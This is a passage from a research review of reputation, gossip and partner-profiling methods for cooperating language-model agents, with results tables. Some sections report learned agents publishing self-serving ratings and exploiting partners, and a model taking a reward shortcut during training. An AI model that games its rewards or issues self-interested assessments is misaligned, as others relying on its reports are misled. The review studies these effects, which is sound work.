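Simple Standing always recovers from disagreements, but it still lost to defection because it gives a bad agent a good rating for refusing another bad agent. Defectors can therefore regain good ratings by refusing one another, and this gets easier as they become more common. L4, L5 and Stern Judging have the same flaw. In populations with equal numbers of rule-followers, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, agents using Simple Standing rated 31% of the defectors good. Agents using Stern Judging rated 50% of them good, so their opinions were no better than chance.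 Under Consistent Standing, by contrast, a bad donor that meets a bad recipient must help to regain a good rating.

Simple Standing looks much better in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022), which divides a population into groups that each share one set of opinions. With b = 2, c = 1 and 2% errors, a population of agents that help only good recipients could resist a few defectors under Simple Standing with any number of groups, but under Stern Judging, cooperation became unstable when there were too many groups. This result is compatible with the less favorable one because resisting a few defectors is easier than displacing an established majority of them. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations of L3 to L6, once everyone defected, a single agent with another rule had less than one chance in a thousand of converting the population.

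Researchers disagree somewhat about how much private opinions harm cooperation. Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017), in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, also found that cooperation became unstable, but reported that discriminating agents and unconditional cooperators could coexist stably. Hilbe and colleagues saw such mixtures last a considerable time when agents tried random rules more often. Under L1 and Staying, though, defectors could still invade these mixtures by chance.

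Agents' opinions of strangers usually had little effect on the simulated reputations, except under the Staying rule. Under that rule, a bad donor can become good only by helping a good recipient, so if everyone starts out bad, nobody can ever become good.

### Graded scores, other viewpoints and forgiveness

One proposed repair replaces the good-or-bad rating with a score. In Schmid and colleagues' model, each agent scores every other agent on a scale such as −5 to 5. An action that is good under the rule adds a point, and a bad one subtracts a point. Agents treat anyone with a score of zero or more as good. If Cedar's score with Ash is 4, Ash's misperception lowers it to 3, and Ash continues to help Cedar.

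With these scores, four of the leading eight achieved cooperation rates well above 75% even when observers misread 10% of actions. Populations also recovered from a single disagreement more often and more quickly, with recovery time proportional to N for all eight rules. All agents in the model use the same scale and threshold, an assumption that is doubtful when agents have different owners.

Graded scores also make opinions slower to change when they should. If a cooperator with a score of 5 starts defecting, it keeps its good standing through five observed refusals and loses it at the sixth. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* finds that when reputations respond only weakly to behaviour, cooperation needs a higher benefit-to-cost ratio to remain stable.

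Another repair changes whose opinion of the recipient an observer uses. Birch condemned Ash for refusing Cedar because Birch rated Cedar good. If Birch had used Ash's rating of Cedar, it would have considered the refusal justified. *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin, 2019) calls this empathy and represents it as the probability E that an observer uses the donor's opinion of the recipient instead of its own.

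In their simulations of 100 agents that could copy more successful strategies, average cooperation ranged from almost none to almost complete as E rose from 0 to 1. Stern Judging produced the most cooperation when E was high, but image scoring did better when E was low, because it ignores the recipient's reputation and so gives observers less to disagree about. Software agents would have difficulty finding out what the donor believed. If observers ask, a selfish donor can excuse any refusal by saying that it thought the recipient was bad.

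Generosity is a third approach. An agent may sometimes help a recipient that it rates bad, or sometimes give a donor a good rating when the rule calls for a bad one. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* considers both forms. Lab Manager reports that Joshua Plotkin's group at the University of Pennsylvania, using a mathematical model published in *Nature*, found that observers can sustain cooperation by looking at several of an agent's actions and forgiving some bad ones. The group calls this method "look twice, forgive once".

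Suppose an observer looks at two actions and condemns an agent only if both seem bad. With a 5% error rate, it will wrongly condemn a reliable helper one time in 400. But about three times in four, it will also approve of an agent that refuses to help half the time. Forgiving at random can also create new disagreements, since Birch might forgive Ash while Cedar does not.

Populations may also benefit from members whose behaviour makes defectors easier to identify. *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) models humans and artificial agents playing the donation game together. Under private reputations, the humans struggle to tell a refusal meant as punishment from an exploitative one, so cooperators end up with reputations close to those of defectors. Artificial agents that help only good recipients widen the gap, partly because they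 interact more often than humans do and so give observers more evidence. In a version with public reputations, artificial agents that help everyone encourage the humans to defect. The artificial agents follow fixed strategies, so the model doesn't show how a system that learns would behave.

### How much gossip cooperation needs

The agents in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations never talked to one another. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) adds a very simple form of gossip. After everyone has played everyone, each observer judges each donor by one randomly chosen interaction. Then, in each of T rounds of gossip, every agent picks a random peer for each target and adopts that peer's opinion of the target. Agents don't consider whether the peer is reliable, and they pass on only "good" or "bad", unlike language models that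 gossip in sentences.

This copying makes opinions more alike without making them more accurate. If 60 of 100 agents rate a target good, the expected number after a round of copying is still 60, but the actual number might be 56 or 65. The number keeps drifting until everyone agrees. The population has a 60% chance of settling on "good" and a 40% chance of settling on "bad", whatever the target is like.

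Agreement is still useful because it stops justified refusals from looking like bad conduct. If Ash had copied Birch's opinion of Cedar, that would have corrected the original error. If Birch had copied Ash's opinion, Cedar would have lost help unfairly, but Birch would have had no reason to condemn Ash.

In a population of N agents, gossip multiplies the amount of disagreement by e^(−τ), where τ = T/N. Kawakatsu and colleagues calculated how large τ must be under Stern Judging for a population of discriminators, agents that help only good recipients, to resist invasion. Let B be the ratio b/c, u the chance that an observer misjudges an action, and v the chance that a donor fails to help when it means to. Cooperation is impossible to stabilise, even with fully public reputations, unless B exceeds

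B* = 1 / ((1 − 2u)(1 − v)).

Above that level, τ must exceed

τ* = ln[(2 − B/(B − 1/(2(1 − u)))) × B/(B − B*)].

For 100 agents, the formula gives roughly these numbers of gossip rounds between one set of observations and the next:

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Both error rates 2% | Both error rates 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 70 |
| 5 | 12 | 19 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 |

Twelve rounds remove only about 11% of the disagreement, so cooperation doesn't require anything close to consensus. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) derives the same threshold from a more general theory. Past the threshold, cooperation can survive once most agents practise it, but universal defection is also stable, and a population that starts with too many defectors will still end up with everyone defecting.

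The number of rounds also grows with the population. At a ratio of 5 and error rates of 2%, 10,000 agents would need about 1,200 rounds. Kawakatsu and colleagues' second version of gossip avoids this growth by making one randomly chosen agent the source. Each of the others adopts the source's opinion of a target with probability Q, which is equivalent to gossip among peers with τ = −ln(1 − Q²). In the same example, a Q of about one third is enough however many agents there are. A shared source can therefore bring a large system to agreement with little communication, but its mistakes reach about a third of the population at once.

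Q² also plays the same mathematical role as E does in Radzvilavicius and colleagues' model. Consulting a common source and judging from the donor's viewpoint both work by making the observer and the donor use the same opinion of the recipient.

Kawakatsu and colleagues next let agents make mistakes when they copy one another's opinions. If errors in both directions are equally likely, the population needs more gossip to stabilise cooperation. These errors also raise the minimum benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation requires, even when gossip goes on forever.

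When agents tend to turn bad reports into good ones, the population needs less gossip to stabilise cooperation under Stern Judging, Simple Standing and Shunning, a harsher rule that approves only of helping good recipients. A bias towards bad reports makes cooperation harder to stabilise under Simple Standing and Shunning. Under Stern Judging, its effect depends on the amount of noise. If copying errors are fairly common, a slight negative bias is harmful but a strong one helps, because when nearly everyone agrees that a target is bad, nearly everyone also approves of refusing it. The population may then need even less gossip than it would with perfect copying. Cooperation can be stable without a high rate of helping, however, since agents that wrongly condemn one another will often refuse to help.

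All the agents in this model have the same bias, and none chooses what to say for its own advantage. Kawakatsu and colleagues note earlier work in which dishonest gossips sometimes did better than honest ones, which usually reduced cooperation.

### Learning to manage a reputation

Agents in these models either keep a fixed rule or copy one from a more successful peer. An agent that learns from its own rewards has a harder task, because the benefit of helping someone comes later, from other agents whose opinions of it depend on whether it helped. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which learning agents didn't begin to cooperate unless the researchers added some agents with fixed strategies or gave the learners an extra reward.

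In Lin and colleagues' version of the donation game, a donor gives any amount from 0 to 1, and the recipient then publishes a rating of the donor, also from 0 to 1. The learner chooses how much to give and what ratings to publish. It trains a small model of each opponent's behaviour from their past interactions and uses these models to simulate a series of games. Because every step in the simulation is differentiable, the learner can calculate how a small change in its policy would affect its total reward, including the indirect effects.

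For example, suppose that giving 0.1 more lowers the learner's payoff by 0.1 and raises the recipient's rating of the learner by 0.08. If the learner's reputation is the average of four ratings, it rises by 0.02. If future donors give 0.5 more for each extra point of reputation, each gives 0.01 more, which is worth 0.05 to the learner when b is 5. Two such donations therefore offset the learner's loss from the extra gift. The full calculation, called the reciprocity gradient, adds up the effects along every path of this kind, including those through the reputations of third parties.

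In the main test, one learner faced a group in which some opponents always defected and others gave more when both their own reputation and their partner's were high. The learner reached 99% of the payoff of a full-cooperation benchmark, the same as when it had direct access to its opponents' policies. Standard reinforcement learning methods, which estimate the value of actions from sampled rewards, learned to give almost nothing to anyone.

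The learner's payoff fell to 79% of the benchmark when each pair met only once in each role, which is closer to pure indirect reciprocity. The learner still adjusted its gifts to the recipient, but it published the same rating whatever the donor had done. The method was also tested under easier conditions than the leading eight, with public ratings and only one learner in a population whose rules stay fixed. It doesn't address the disagreements that arise when opinions are private.

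The learner chooses its ratings to increase its own reward, so they are not estimates in the usual sense. Against opponents that give more when they have a good reputation, its best policy is to rate them favourably, which raises their standing. In a further test based on the prisoner's dilemma, where both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate, the learner faced two opponents that used Stern Judging, and it learned to exploit partners in good standing. An agent that copied this learner's ratings, as the agents in the gossip model do, would adopt opinions chosen to benefit the learner.

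## Explicit Trait Inference and profiles written by language models

In the donation game, a "bad" rating doesn't show whether an agent refused to help or tried and failed. Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, proposed having language models record this difference. In their method, an agent rates each of its partners after every interaction and reads the ratings before it next acts.

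The ratings cover warmth and competence, two dimensions social psychologists use to describe how people judge one another. Warmth covers a partner's intentions, and competence covers its ability to carry them out, much like Castelfranchi and Falcone's distinction between willingness and ability. Abdurahman and colleagues split each dimension into four traits. The competence traits are execution ability, reliability, adaptability and efficiency. The warmth traits are goal alignment, collaboration, trustworthiness and maliciousness, which counts against the partner. The definitions are narrow so that a model doesn't rate a partner as incompetent for being uncooperative. Execution ability, for example, means carrying out the chosen action successfully, whether or not it was a good choice.

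The method needs no training. After an interaction, the agent's language model receives a description of the task, the history of actions and results, and the eight definitions. It rates each trait from 1 to 7, or marks it as not applicable, and gives two or three sentences of evidence. Its instructions are to look for stable patterns and not to dwell on isolated events. The program then adds the latest profiles to the agent's context, the text that the model reads before it plans, acts or sends a message.

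### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Abdurahman and colleagues first tested the method in two classic games. In the stag hunt, two players choose at the same time whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Either player can catch a hare alone, for 2 points. If both hunt the stag, each gets 5 points, but a player that hunts it alone gets nothing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either stays silent or testifies against the other. Each loses 0.5 points if both stay silent and 2 if both testify, so mutual silence is better for both. But if only one testifies, that player loses nothing and the other loses 10. Each player therefore does better by testifying, whatever the other does.

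The agent in these tests was Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. It played 50 rounds against a scripted partner with two settings. Warmth was the partner's chance of choosing the cooperative move, and competence was its chance of carrying out the chosen move successfully. Each was set to 0 or 1, or to 0.15 or 0.85 in a noisy version. A comparison agent saw the same history and reasoned about it step by step, but wrote no profiles.

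Here is a shortened version of a profile from the noisy stag hunt. The partner usually hunted hares and usually caught them.

| Trait | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Execution ability | 5 | Almost always catches the hare |
| Reliability | 3 | Fails occasionally |
| Adaptability | 2 | Keeps hunting hares after coordination on the stag fails |
| Efficiency | 6 | Gets steady points for little risk |
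| Goal alignment | 2 | Seldom tries for the stag |
| Collaboration | 1 | Makes no attempt to coordinate |
| Trustworthiness | 5 | Selfish but consistent, with no deception |
| Maliciousness | 1 | Shows no intent to harm |

The profile describes the partner well and distinguishes selfishness from malice, but all eight ratings describe a script with only two settings. The low ratings for goal alignment and collaboration both come from the partner rarely hunting the stag, so a reader that treated them as separate evidence would count the same behavior twice. The profile also has no field for the number of rounds it is based on. A reader would have to guess from the wording whether it rests on five observations or fifty, whereas a Beta count would show this.

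To measure accuracy, Abdurahman and colleagues asked the agent in every round whether its partner was cooperative and whether it was competent. They scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Judgement | All partners: no profiles | With profiles | Noisy partners: no profiles | With profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, competence | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
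| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Stag hunt, competence | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Stag hunt, cooperation | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.80 |

Profiles helped most when the partner's behaviour was noisy. They made little difference to judgements of competence in the stag hunt, which were already good.

The agents also played better. In the stag hunt, the agent without profiles fell 65% short of the best possible payoff, and the agent with profiles fell 15% short, a reduction of 77%. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shortfall went from 135% to 78%, a reduction of 42%. (It can exceed 100% because the payoffs there are losses.)

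These games are easier than they sound, because a scripted partner never retaliates or rewards. The agent only has to find the best reply to fixed odds. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, when the partner's move fails, the agent loses 5 points if it testified but only 0.5 if it stayed silent. So the best reply is to testify against a competent partner and stay silent with an incompetent one, however cooperative the partner is. In the stag hunt, the agent has to judge both competence and cooperativeness, because hunting the stag is worthwhile only when the partner is likely to join in and succeed.

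### Teams in MultiAgentBench

Larger teams give an agent more ways to use a profile, such as reassigning work or checking it more carefully. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, provide a set of tasks for teams of language-model agents, with scores for both the result and the quality of the collaboration or competition. Abdurahman and colleagues used four of the scenarios:

- In Werewolf, nine agents discuss and vote on whom to eliminate. Some are secretly werewolves, and the score measures how well the villagers do against them.
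- In Bargaining, buyers and sellers negotiate over a product and can walk away or change partners.
- In Coding, three agents work on shared code, either as peers or under a central planner.
- In Research, five agents write a research proposal together.

They ran each scenario 100 times with Qwen3-8B and with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents without profiles already had task-specific reasoning instructions. In some runs, one model acted and the other wrote the profiles. The table gives task scores, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant gain over agents without profiles.

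| Scenario | Acting model | No profiles | Profiles by GPT-4o-mini | Profiles by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | GPT-4o-mini | 25.26 | 29.54 | 36.46* |
| | Qwen3-8B | 43.28 | 49.97 | 55.75* |
| Bargaining | GPT-4o-mini | 57.16 | 57.04 | 58.83 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 59.11 | 55.74 | 60.48* |
| Coding, peers | GPT-4o-mini | 51.21 | 53.31* | 52.84* |
| | Qwen3-8B | 57.41 | 56.44 | 56.82 |
| Coding, planner | GPT-4o-mini | 45.79 | 50.69* | 50.22* |
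| | Qwen3-8B | 45.75 | 52.13* | 52.98* |
| Research | GPT-4o-mini | 69.83 | 68.32 | 70.31 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 62.84 | 75.99* | 69.98* |

The gains were largest in Werewolf, where judging the other players is most of the task. They were small at best in Bargaining. Coding improved for both models under a planner, but among peers it improved only for GPT-4o-mini, and only slightly.

Coordination scores, which another language model assigned using a rubric, rose more widely, but higher scores don't always come with better results. When Qwen3-8B coded among peers with its own profiles, its coordination score rose from 74.29 to 86.46 while its task score fell slightly.

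In Research and in Coding among peers, agents with profiles also used about twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), so some of the benefit may come from extra discussion. Abdurahman and colleagues reply that profiles also helped in Werewolf and in Coding under a planner, where the rules limit how much the agents can do.

In Werewolf, the profiles contained some information about the hidden roles. Villagers received trustworthiness ratings about 0.75 points higher than werewolves, and low trustworthiness or high maliciousness ratings predicted which player the group would vote out next. This doesn't prove that the ratings caused the votes, since both could come from the same suspicions about the conversation. The runs in which one model read the other's profiles are better evidence.

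### Profiles from another model

Villagers played by GPT-4o-mini won 26% of their games without profiles, 32% with profiles written by GPT-4o-mini and 44% with profiles written by Qwen3-8B. The acting model and its instructions were the same in the last two cases, so the difference must come from the content of the profiles. Qwen3-8B was the better Werewolf player, winning 54% of games without profiles, and its profiles apparently let GPT-4o-mini use some of its judgement.

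GPT-4o-mini's profiles, by contrast, lowered Qwen3-8B's task score in Bargaining from 59.11 to 55.74. Abdurahman and colleagues attribute the drop to a positivity bias. Outside Coding, GPT-4o-mini gave most partners similar, mildly favourable ratings and generic advice, while Qwen3-8B used the whole scale. In Coding, where error messages make it harder to rate a partner too favourably, the two models gave similar ratings and their profiles had similar effects.

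For example, both models rated the same seller, which kept asking for $11.26 even when a buyer opened with a different price. Qwen3-8B gave it 2 for adaptability and 2 for collaboration. GPT-4o-mini noted the same rigidity but gave it 4 for each. Across the seven favourable traits, Qwen3-8B's ratings ranged from 2 to 5 and averaged 3.7, while GPT-4o-mini's ranged from 4 to 6 and averaged 5.

Both models gave the seller its lowest ratings on adaptability and collaboration, so a reader that knew how GPT-4o-mini tends to rate could partly correct for it. Koster's agents learned this kind of translation from shared experience. It can undo a constant upward shift, but it can't recover differences that the writer never recorded. If every partner gets a 5, an agent can't use the ratings to assign work or, as in *Epistemic Context Learning*, to decide whose advice to follow.

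In Bargaining, bland profiles could also appear helpful to a team that monitored only the quality of the conversation. With GPT-4o-mini's profiles, Qwen3-8B's coordination score rose from 74.98 to 88.78, the highest in that scenario, but its task score fell. Its token use more than doubled, and the average number of agents contributing to each milestone fell from 1.54 to 1.28.

Leniency varies in larger groups of models too. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) reports that when 12 models scored one another's answers, those that received higher scores tended to give lower ones, with a correlation of −0.685. This doesn't establish that strict judges are more accurate. Positivity bias also doesn't easily explain the results in Research, where GPT-4o-mini's ratings were again bunched together, yet its profiles raised Qwen3-8B's task score more than Qwen3-8B's own profiles did.

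Other kinds of notes can lose their value when another model reads them. In *MemCollab* (2026), memory drawn only from a 32-billion-parameter model's attempts at problems lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test from 50.6% to 42.7%. Notes on how to solve a problem depend on their writer's abilities. Profiles should transfer more easily because a partner's failure rate doesn't depend on who reads about it, though the right response to a weak partner may still depend on the reader's own skills.

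None of these exchanges involved a reporter with interests of its own. The second model wrote the profiles for the acting agent, which had no reason to suspect them. Werewolves could mislead the profile writer through their behaviour, but they couldn't submit a false profile.

### Frozen profiles and new games

Writing a new profile after every round takes a lot of computation and should be unnecessary if dispositions are stable. Abdurahman and colleagues had agents play 25 rounds against a scripted partner, then froze the profile. The agents began a new game against a partner with the same settings, with the frozen profile as their only record of the first game. In a second test, the agents carried a frozen profile from the stag hunt to the prisoner's dilemma, or the reverse.

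The F1 scores were as follows. The range in the second column covers the two tests, each of which had its own group of agents with continuous updates.

| Judgement | No profile | Updated every round | Frozen, same game | Frozen, from the other game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, competence | 0.69 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | 0.43 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
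| Stag hunt, competence | 0.85 | 0.85–0.88 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Stag hunt, cooperation | 0.52 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

Frozen profiles from the same game kept most of the benefit. They had an advantage in the early rounds, when an agent starting without a profile has too little evidence to build a good one. Profiles from the stag hunt worked well in the prisoner's dilemma, but transfer in the other direction was weak. In the stag hunt, agents with prisoner's dilemma profiles judged competence slightly worse than agents with no profile. Abdurahman and colleagues point out that cooperation is harder to infer in the prisoner's dilemma, so these profiles were probably less accurate from the start.

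The script in this test also had the same chance of cooperating in both games, so its disposition in one was guaranteed to carry over to the other. Real models are less consistent. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, had 41 models play six economic games. Play came close to the best outcome for the group 64% of the time in a game where the least active player's effort limits everyone's payoff, but only 0.5% of the time in a game where players draw from a common resource. A high warmth rating from the first game would poorly predict behavior in the second.

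Behaviour in games may still help predict performance in practical work. Kumar and colleagues then put the same models in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. In one game, players withdraw from a shared pool to improve their own contribution. Models that withdrew more produced reports that were less accurate, less complete and of lower quality, even after adjusting for model size and three benchmark scores. Other results were mixed. Models that made more effort in the game where the least active player limits the outcome wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete.

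These associations are less certain than their narrow error margins suggest. The regression uses 3,473 combinations of model and conditions, but a model's behaviour in the games is the same in all of its combinations, so there are effectively only 41 cases to compare. Two nearly identical games also have large effects of opposite sign on report quality, which often happens when predictors are closely correlated.

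Abdurahman and colleagues suggest that a profile of an agent formed during code debugging could guide collaboration with it on research. This would use evidence about one skill to judge another, and results from two games with the same scripted partner can't show whether that works.

### When the partner changes

A profile that an agent never updates is useful only while the partner stays the same. To test continuous updating, Abdurahman and colleagues switched the scripted partner's traits after round 25 of 50, for example from competent to incompetent, and then measured how well agents judged the new traits.

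| Judgement after the switch | No profiles | With profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, competence | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Stag hunt, competence | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Stag hunt, cooperation | 0.46 | 0.45 |

In the stag hunt, agents with profiles were worse than agents without them at judging competence, no better at judging cooperation, and less likely to choose the best move. When a cooperative partner turned uncooperative, the agents with profiles often kept proposing the stag for several rounds, citing evidence from before the switch.

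The instruction to find stable patterns is a likely cause. An agent that gave every round equal weight would have 25 rounds of old behaviour recorded at the switch, and the new behaviour would not count equally until round 50, when the test ends. Agents without profiles already judged competence well in the stag hunt, so a profile did little except slow their adjustment to the switch. In the prisoner's dilemma, their judgements were so poor that even a slow profile improved them.

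Some of the delay would remain without the profiles. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple statistical models to extract estimates of an opponent from a language model's internal activity. Early in a repeated game, these estimates changed by about as much as Bayes' rule requires. Later they changed too little, and by round 10 their correlation with the correct updates was less than half its initial value. The opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to recover from the model's internal activity, so the model may be especially likely to miss a change of behaviour in the middle of a long game.

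Abdurahman and colleagues propose giving recent rounds more weight, showing the model only a recent window of the history, or asking it whether the partner has changed. They didn't test these repairs, but simple arithmetic suggests the first two could work. New behaviour would fill most of a ten-round window after six rounds. If each round's weight fell by 10% with every later round, new behaviour would outweigh the old after seven. The estimates would probably be less steady, as they were in Regan and colleagues' BLADE model, and steadiness is what made profiles useful against noisy partners.

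### Larger models and other traits

The main results come from two small models, and the benefits may shrink as models improve. In a preliminary test with o3, a larger OpenAI reasoning model, villagers won 99% of Werewolf games without profiles and 97% with them. Their coordination score rose from 82.12 to 84.94 with profiles. In Coding among peers, the task score rose from 51.43 to 52.37, but the coordination score fell from 85.16 to 81.30. Werewolf was too easy for o3 to reveal much benefit from profiles, and profiles might help more in a harder social task.

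The eight traits are also fixed, which makes profiles easy to compare, but some traits may be irrelevant to a given job and the list may omit others that matter. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model choose the variables. After each of an opponent's moves, the model lists intermediate beliefs that could have led from what the opponent saw to what it did. The program adds these to a graph and keeps only the ones that recur most often. The result can fit a particular opponent more closely, but two agents that built their graphs separately might have few variables in common to exchange.

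### The "Mind or Message?" audit

Some of the eight traits, such as trustworthiness and maliciousness, depend on what a partner privately intends. Li, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) objected in *Mind or Message?* that language models may follow what a partner says without working out the private state behind it.

Li and colleagues ran 160 negotiations between pairs of agents, each over five issues. Each agent had a secret table showing how many points each issue was worth to it. The researchers then kept the transcripts fixed and asked a language model 2,880 sets of questions about them, changing one factor at a time.

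Reading a transcript from one side's position, the model identified the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. It did better when asked what the other side believed its own side's top priority was. For example, if a buyer cares most about delivery but the seller thinks the buyer cares most about price, the correct answer from the buyer's position is "price". The model's answer matched the other side's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents track the conversation much better than they infer the other side's actual priorities.

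That comparison is weaker than it looks because a single model answered for both sides. When it reads the same transcript twice, its answers will tend to agree even if it doesn't really understand either negotiator. Half of the negotiations also allowed agents to misrepresent their priorities, so full accuracy may have been impossible from the transcript.

A better-supported finding is that the model projected its own interests onto the partner. Li and colleagues made the model an outside reader with a stake of its own. Given the same partner and transcript, it named the partner's top priority correctly 66.6% of the time when its secret table matched the partner's, but 51.6% of the time when its table was the inverse. Rewriting the partner's messages in a different tone changed accuracy by only 5.3 points, and calling the partner senior or junior made no difference. The model's stated confidence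 was little help in spotting mistakes, since it averaged 0.54 when the model was right and 0.52 when it was wrong.

The objection has less force against Explicit Trait Inference in the economic games, where the scripted partners said nothing and the profiles had to come from moves and results. In Coding, error messages also provide evidence for the competence ratings. In Werewolf, every werewolf pretends to be a villager, but the ratings still distinguished the two groups to some extent, which they couldn't have done if they had simply reflected what players claimed to be.

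Projection is more worrying when agents share profiles, because a buyer's profile of a seller may partly describe the buyer, and a reader with different interests couldn't tell which part. Li and colleagues tested preferences rather than traits and used one reader model, so the size of the effect on profiles is unknown. They suggest making the agent commit to a view of its partner before it sees its own stakes, which would be easy to add to a profile-writing prompt.

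Even an accurate estimate may not help the agent that has it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave some agents a ranked list of the other side's real preferences before they negotiated the sale of a car. The agents mentioned these preferences early and accurately in their reasoning. But when only the seller had the list, the buyer ended up with a better deal and the seller with a worse one, because the seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without getting enough in return. Making agents state before each offer what they would concede and demand didn't make the final deals more efficient.

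Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap in simple repeated games. The best reply to the estimate they read from a model's internal activity would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. Writing that estimate into the prompt changed the model's moves but didn't reliably raise its payoff. This seems at odds with the gains from written profiles in the stag hunt, though the two experiments used different models, games and forms of estimate. The stag hunt may also be a game where a profile is unusually easy to use, since a correct one leaves little doubt about the best move. Even with a correct profile, an agent selling a car on ten different terms still has to work out which ones to give up and what to ask for in exchange.

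## Epistemic Context Learning and weighting advice by the adviser's record

Choosing whose answer to accept is a simpler use of a profile than negotiating a car sale, but language models can fail at it too. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, January 2026) studies this problem and proposes a method of the same name. In the basic set-up, a model answers a maths or coding question that two peers have already answered. It also sees how each peer answered five earlier questions. One peer is always right and the other is always wrong, so the history should make the choice easy.

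A model often can't check an answer to a question it finds hard, so a confident wrong explanation may look better to it than a short correct one. Its peers' records can help, because telling which peer has usually been right can be easier than telling who is right this time.

### Swapped reliability and wrong peers

Zhou and colleagues first trained two models of about three billion parameters by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer. In one version, the model saw only the peers' answers to the current question, and in the other it also saw their reasoning.

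Two diagnostic tests then changed how the peers behaved on the final question. In the swapped test, the formerly reliable peer gives a wrong answer and the formerly unreliable one gives the right answer, so a model that relies on the record should be misled. In the all-wrong test, both peers give wrong answers. Here are the maths results for one of the models, Qwen 2.5-3B:

| Peers on the final question | Answers only | Answers and reasoning |
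|---|---|---|
| Same as in the history | 73.0% | 86.5% |
| Swapped | 62.2% | 81.1% |
| Both wrong | 5.4% | 48.7% |

When the model could see the peers' reasoning, swapping them made little difference. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 81.1%, a difference of two questions if the test had only 37, as the percentages suggest. On coding questions, it rose slightly, from 86.5% to 89.2%. The model had apparently learned to pick the better argument and mostly ignored the record, which is the right thing to do when the peers swap. When this model saw only the peers' answers, the record may have had some influence, but the other model's maths accuracy rose after the swap.

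The results were worse when both peers were wrong. Qwen 2.5-3B answered 64.9% of the maths questions correctly after similar training without peers. After training with peers, it answered only 5.4% correctly when shown two wrong answers with no reasoning attached. Zhou and colleagues call this blind conformity, because the model follows its peers even on questions it could have answered alone. The training probably encouraged this, because one of the two peers was always right during training, so the model could rely on choosing between their answers.

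### Writing the profile before seeing the question

Epistemic Context Learning splits the task into two steps. First, the model receives only the history and writes a profile of its peers. Then it receives this profile, the current question and the peers' current answers, but not the history. The profile covers only which peers tend to be right, so it is much narrower than the trait ratings in Explicit Trait Inference. It can be a free-form summary or a single line naming the most trustworthy peer.

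For the version that names a peer, Zhou and colleagues rewarded each step separately during training. They gave the first step 1 point for naming the reliable peer and 0 otherwise, and rewarded the second for a correct answer. Rewarding only the final answer would give a confusing signal for the first step, because the answer can be wrong after a good profile or correct after a bad one.

Hiding the current question prevents the model from earning the naming reward without using the history. In the training data, the reliable peer is also right about the current question, so a model that can see the question can find the most convincing answer and name whoever gave it. When Zhou and colleagues added the naming reward to a one-step version, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy in the answers-only setting fell from 73.0% to 62.2% on maths and from 75.7% to 55.4% on coding. They attribute the drop to this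 kind of shortcut.

Separating the steps helped even before any training. On coding questions with answers only, it raised the same model's accuracy from 50.0% to 75.7%. After training, the results on maths were as follows:

| Method | Answers only | Answers and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 73.0% | 86.5% |
| Two steps, reward for the final answer only | 75.7% | 94.6% |
| Two steps, with the naming reward | 81.1% | 100.0% |

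The naming reward requires someone to know which peer is reliable. Zhou and colleagues knew because they had constructed the peers. A company training its agents on real interactions would first have to find out which peers are reliable.

### Four peers and harder questions

The main evaluation used four peers and questions from two multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. In the "natural" version, the strong peer was Gemini 3 Flash and the other three were much smaller models. In the "adversarial" version, one Qwen model wrote all four peers' answers. One peer always argued for the correct answer, and the other three argued persuasively for wrong ones.

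The table gives adversarial results with the peers' reasoning visible. "No history" means the model received the current answers but not the record. The last column is for the version that names a peer. Only the 4-billion-parameter model had extra training.

| Exam | Model | Alone | Peers, no history | Epistemic Context Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 78.9% | 90.0% |
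| | Qwen 3-30B | 75.6% | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 82.2% | 87.8% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 87.8% | 98.9% |
| GPQA | Qwen 3-4B | 55.0% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| | Qwen 3-30B | 72.5% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
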